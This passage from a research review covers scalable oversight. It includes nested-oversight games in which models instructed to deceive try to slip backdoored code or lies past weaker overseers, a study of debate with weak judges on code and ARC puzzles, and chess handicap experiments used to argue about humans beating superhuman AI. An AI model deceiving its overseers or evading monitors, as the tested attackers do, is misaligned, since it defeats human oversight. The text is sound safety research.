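| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Rises a little | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises | Stays about level |

Debate's 51.7 percent is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so their lower scores don't show that Debate is far safer. The last two columns show that extra ability helps the overseer more in Mafia and the attacker more in Backdoor Code, so the same gap can become easier or harder to manage as both sides improve. Results also varied within Debate, where judges improved with general ability on three sets of questions but stayed mostly flat on a fourth.

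These percentages are calculated from fitted lines and assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain fails if any step fails, so three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time all succeed about 51 percent of the time (0.8³). Engels and colleagues calculated that the best number of steps rose with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the best number was two over a middle range of gaps and one beyond that. Nobody ran the full chains, and the opponents were models instructed to deceive, which may behave differently from models that deceive without instructions.

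The value of small steps depended on how performance changed with the gap, as in the bootstrapping experiments, although the two studies measure different things.

A simple rule-governed game can also stop distinguishing better models from worse ones. Engels and colleagues first tested their approach on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the total to 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. As general ability increased, the models' skill at the game was flat at first, then rose, then went flat again once models had found this strategy. Chess is much harder to master completely, but chess endings with few pieces or easy classes of logic formulas could have the same problem.

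### Debate with a weaker judge

A debate result on tasks with certain answers is more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer to a problem and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed with the answer and why. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's defense of its own answer.

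The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 grid puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. An answer counted as correct if it passed the tests or matched the known grid. The judges' scores combine how well they recognized correct answers and how well they recognized wrong ones, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had done its own checking.

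| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

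The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained statistically significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the debate.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case in which a critic corrected the judge and one in which it did not. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. The critic pointed this out and gave the example of three nodes and a total of 3, which is impossible because the smallest total is 5. The judge worked through the example and changed its verdict.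 In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge claimed to verify the program, but it did so by describing a special rule for 0 that the code did not contain.

Rounds of argument after the critic's first message changed almost no verdicts. Pilot debates on mathematics problems with a single final answer went badly because models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes a bad step gives the judge a reason to reject a correct answer. Mathematics is as exact as programming, so a checkable answer is not enough to make debate work.

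The study cannot show whether debate carries over from code to logic, because no pair of models did both. The logic pairs were also among the strongest in the study, so their success may be due partly to the models and partly to the task. Elasky and colleagues chose domains with correct answers because in open-ended work they could not have told whether the judge's labels were right. They hope that critics can also break a research proposal into claims that a judge can check, but they have not tested this. They recommend that anyone planning to rely on debate for a new kind of task first check, on a small labeled sample, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

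### How a better engine overturned a claim about handicaps

A conclusion can also fail to carry over within a single game. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap an amateur needs to beat a superhuman chess program. Titotal, whose estimated rating was about 1100, played the engine Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without two bishops. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about 50 attempts to beat it once.

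The experiment was part of an argument about AI risk. Some people argue that humans could not expect to beat a far more intelligent AI system, however many more resources the humans had. titotal replied that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish should win without its queen. titotal also warned that chess is weak evidence of how large an advantage people would need in a real conflict.

Stockfish is a poor test of what a superhuman player can do without a queen. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, and nearly every move from such a position loses against perfect play, so the search gives little reason to prefer moves that would confuse a person. Neural networks had a different problem. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the project's ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were missing. Without bishops, they seemed to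 play as if the bishops were still on the board.

The Leela developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine avoid forced exchanges of pieces, and later trained networks specifically for handicap games. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* wrote, with some uncertainty, that these networks trained against programs that imitate human players. By December 2024, the version that plays without a queen performed at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time its opponents had.

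By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 who wins 90 percent of games has an opponent rated about 720. Against an opponent rated 2000, the same player would expect to score about one point in 180 games. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different scales, and titotal may have had more time to think than many of Leela's opponents. Still, these problems can't easily account for a gap of more than 1,200 points between the two opponents' ratings.

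Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a test against much stronger people. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a version of Leela over 30 games of blitz. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without one knight. Several grandmasters failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. The bot used a network built for games without a rook, so one built for these odds might do better. Kaufman expects the bot's results to get noticeably worse when opponents have more time.

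titotal's argument is partly right, because people can still beat Leela with a large enough handicap. A commenter who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess lost repeatedly when Leela had no queen, but eventually won when it was missing both bishops and both knights. The estimate of how large the handicap had to be did not hold, however. It applied to a program that had not been built for handicap games, and a specialized one changed the answer within about a year and a half. Any claim that a superhuman system cannot do something calls for the same caution if nobody has yet trained it in that domain.

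Stockfish was superhuman throughout titotal's experiment, but its moves were a poor guide to beating a person from the positions used. An engine's oracle labels are reliable only for the kinds of positions and opponents its search and training prepared it for.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test transfer directly by running the same models and the same weak-to-strong methods across several domains. Wen and colleagues recommend something similar for automated research, with several domains during the search and entirely new datasets afterward. The domains should differ in the properties that skeptics think matter:

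| Domain | Source of correct answers | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | Engines, and tablebases for chess endings | Exact goals and complete information |
| Poker | Specialized programs | Hidden information |
| Formal logic | Certificates | Labels that a program can confirm |
| Weather | Station measurements | Answers that no program computed |
| Medical or legal questions, code review | Panels of experts | Goals without fixed rules |

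The procedure would be the same as in the chess test, with students or members of the public as the weak supervisors on the expert-labeled tasks. Each domain would then produce a ranking of the methods by PGR, and researchers could compare rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of methods. Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on chess and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on medical questions. The squared differences add to 4, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two unrelated rankings of five methods would agree at least that well about once in 15 tries. One such match would therefore be weak evidence, so researchers would need more methods or several expert-labeled tasks. Methods whose scores differ by less than the noise should count as tied.

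Even if the methods rank differently across domains, the conditions that favor each method may still carry over. Before training, researchers could record how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor, how PGR changes with the gap, and whether a critic beats the judge. They could then use the rule-governed domains to predict which method will do best on each expert-labeled task, and write down the prediction before scoring the task.

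Expert panels can only label questions that experts can answer, so this experiment would not test generalization past human level on open-ended tasks. Researchers could partly address this by also ranking the methods twice in each domain that has a superhuman oracle, once on items that strong people can solve and once on items that they cannot. If the two rankings agreed in chess, poker and logic, and also matched the ranking on expert-labeled questions, researchers would have some reason to expect the same ranking to hold for open-ended questions that experts cannot answer. If the rankings differed even in chess, success on expert-labeled questions would be weak evidence of success on questions that experts cannot answer.
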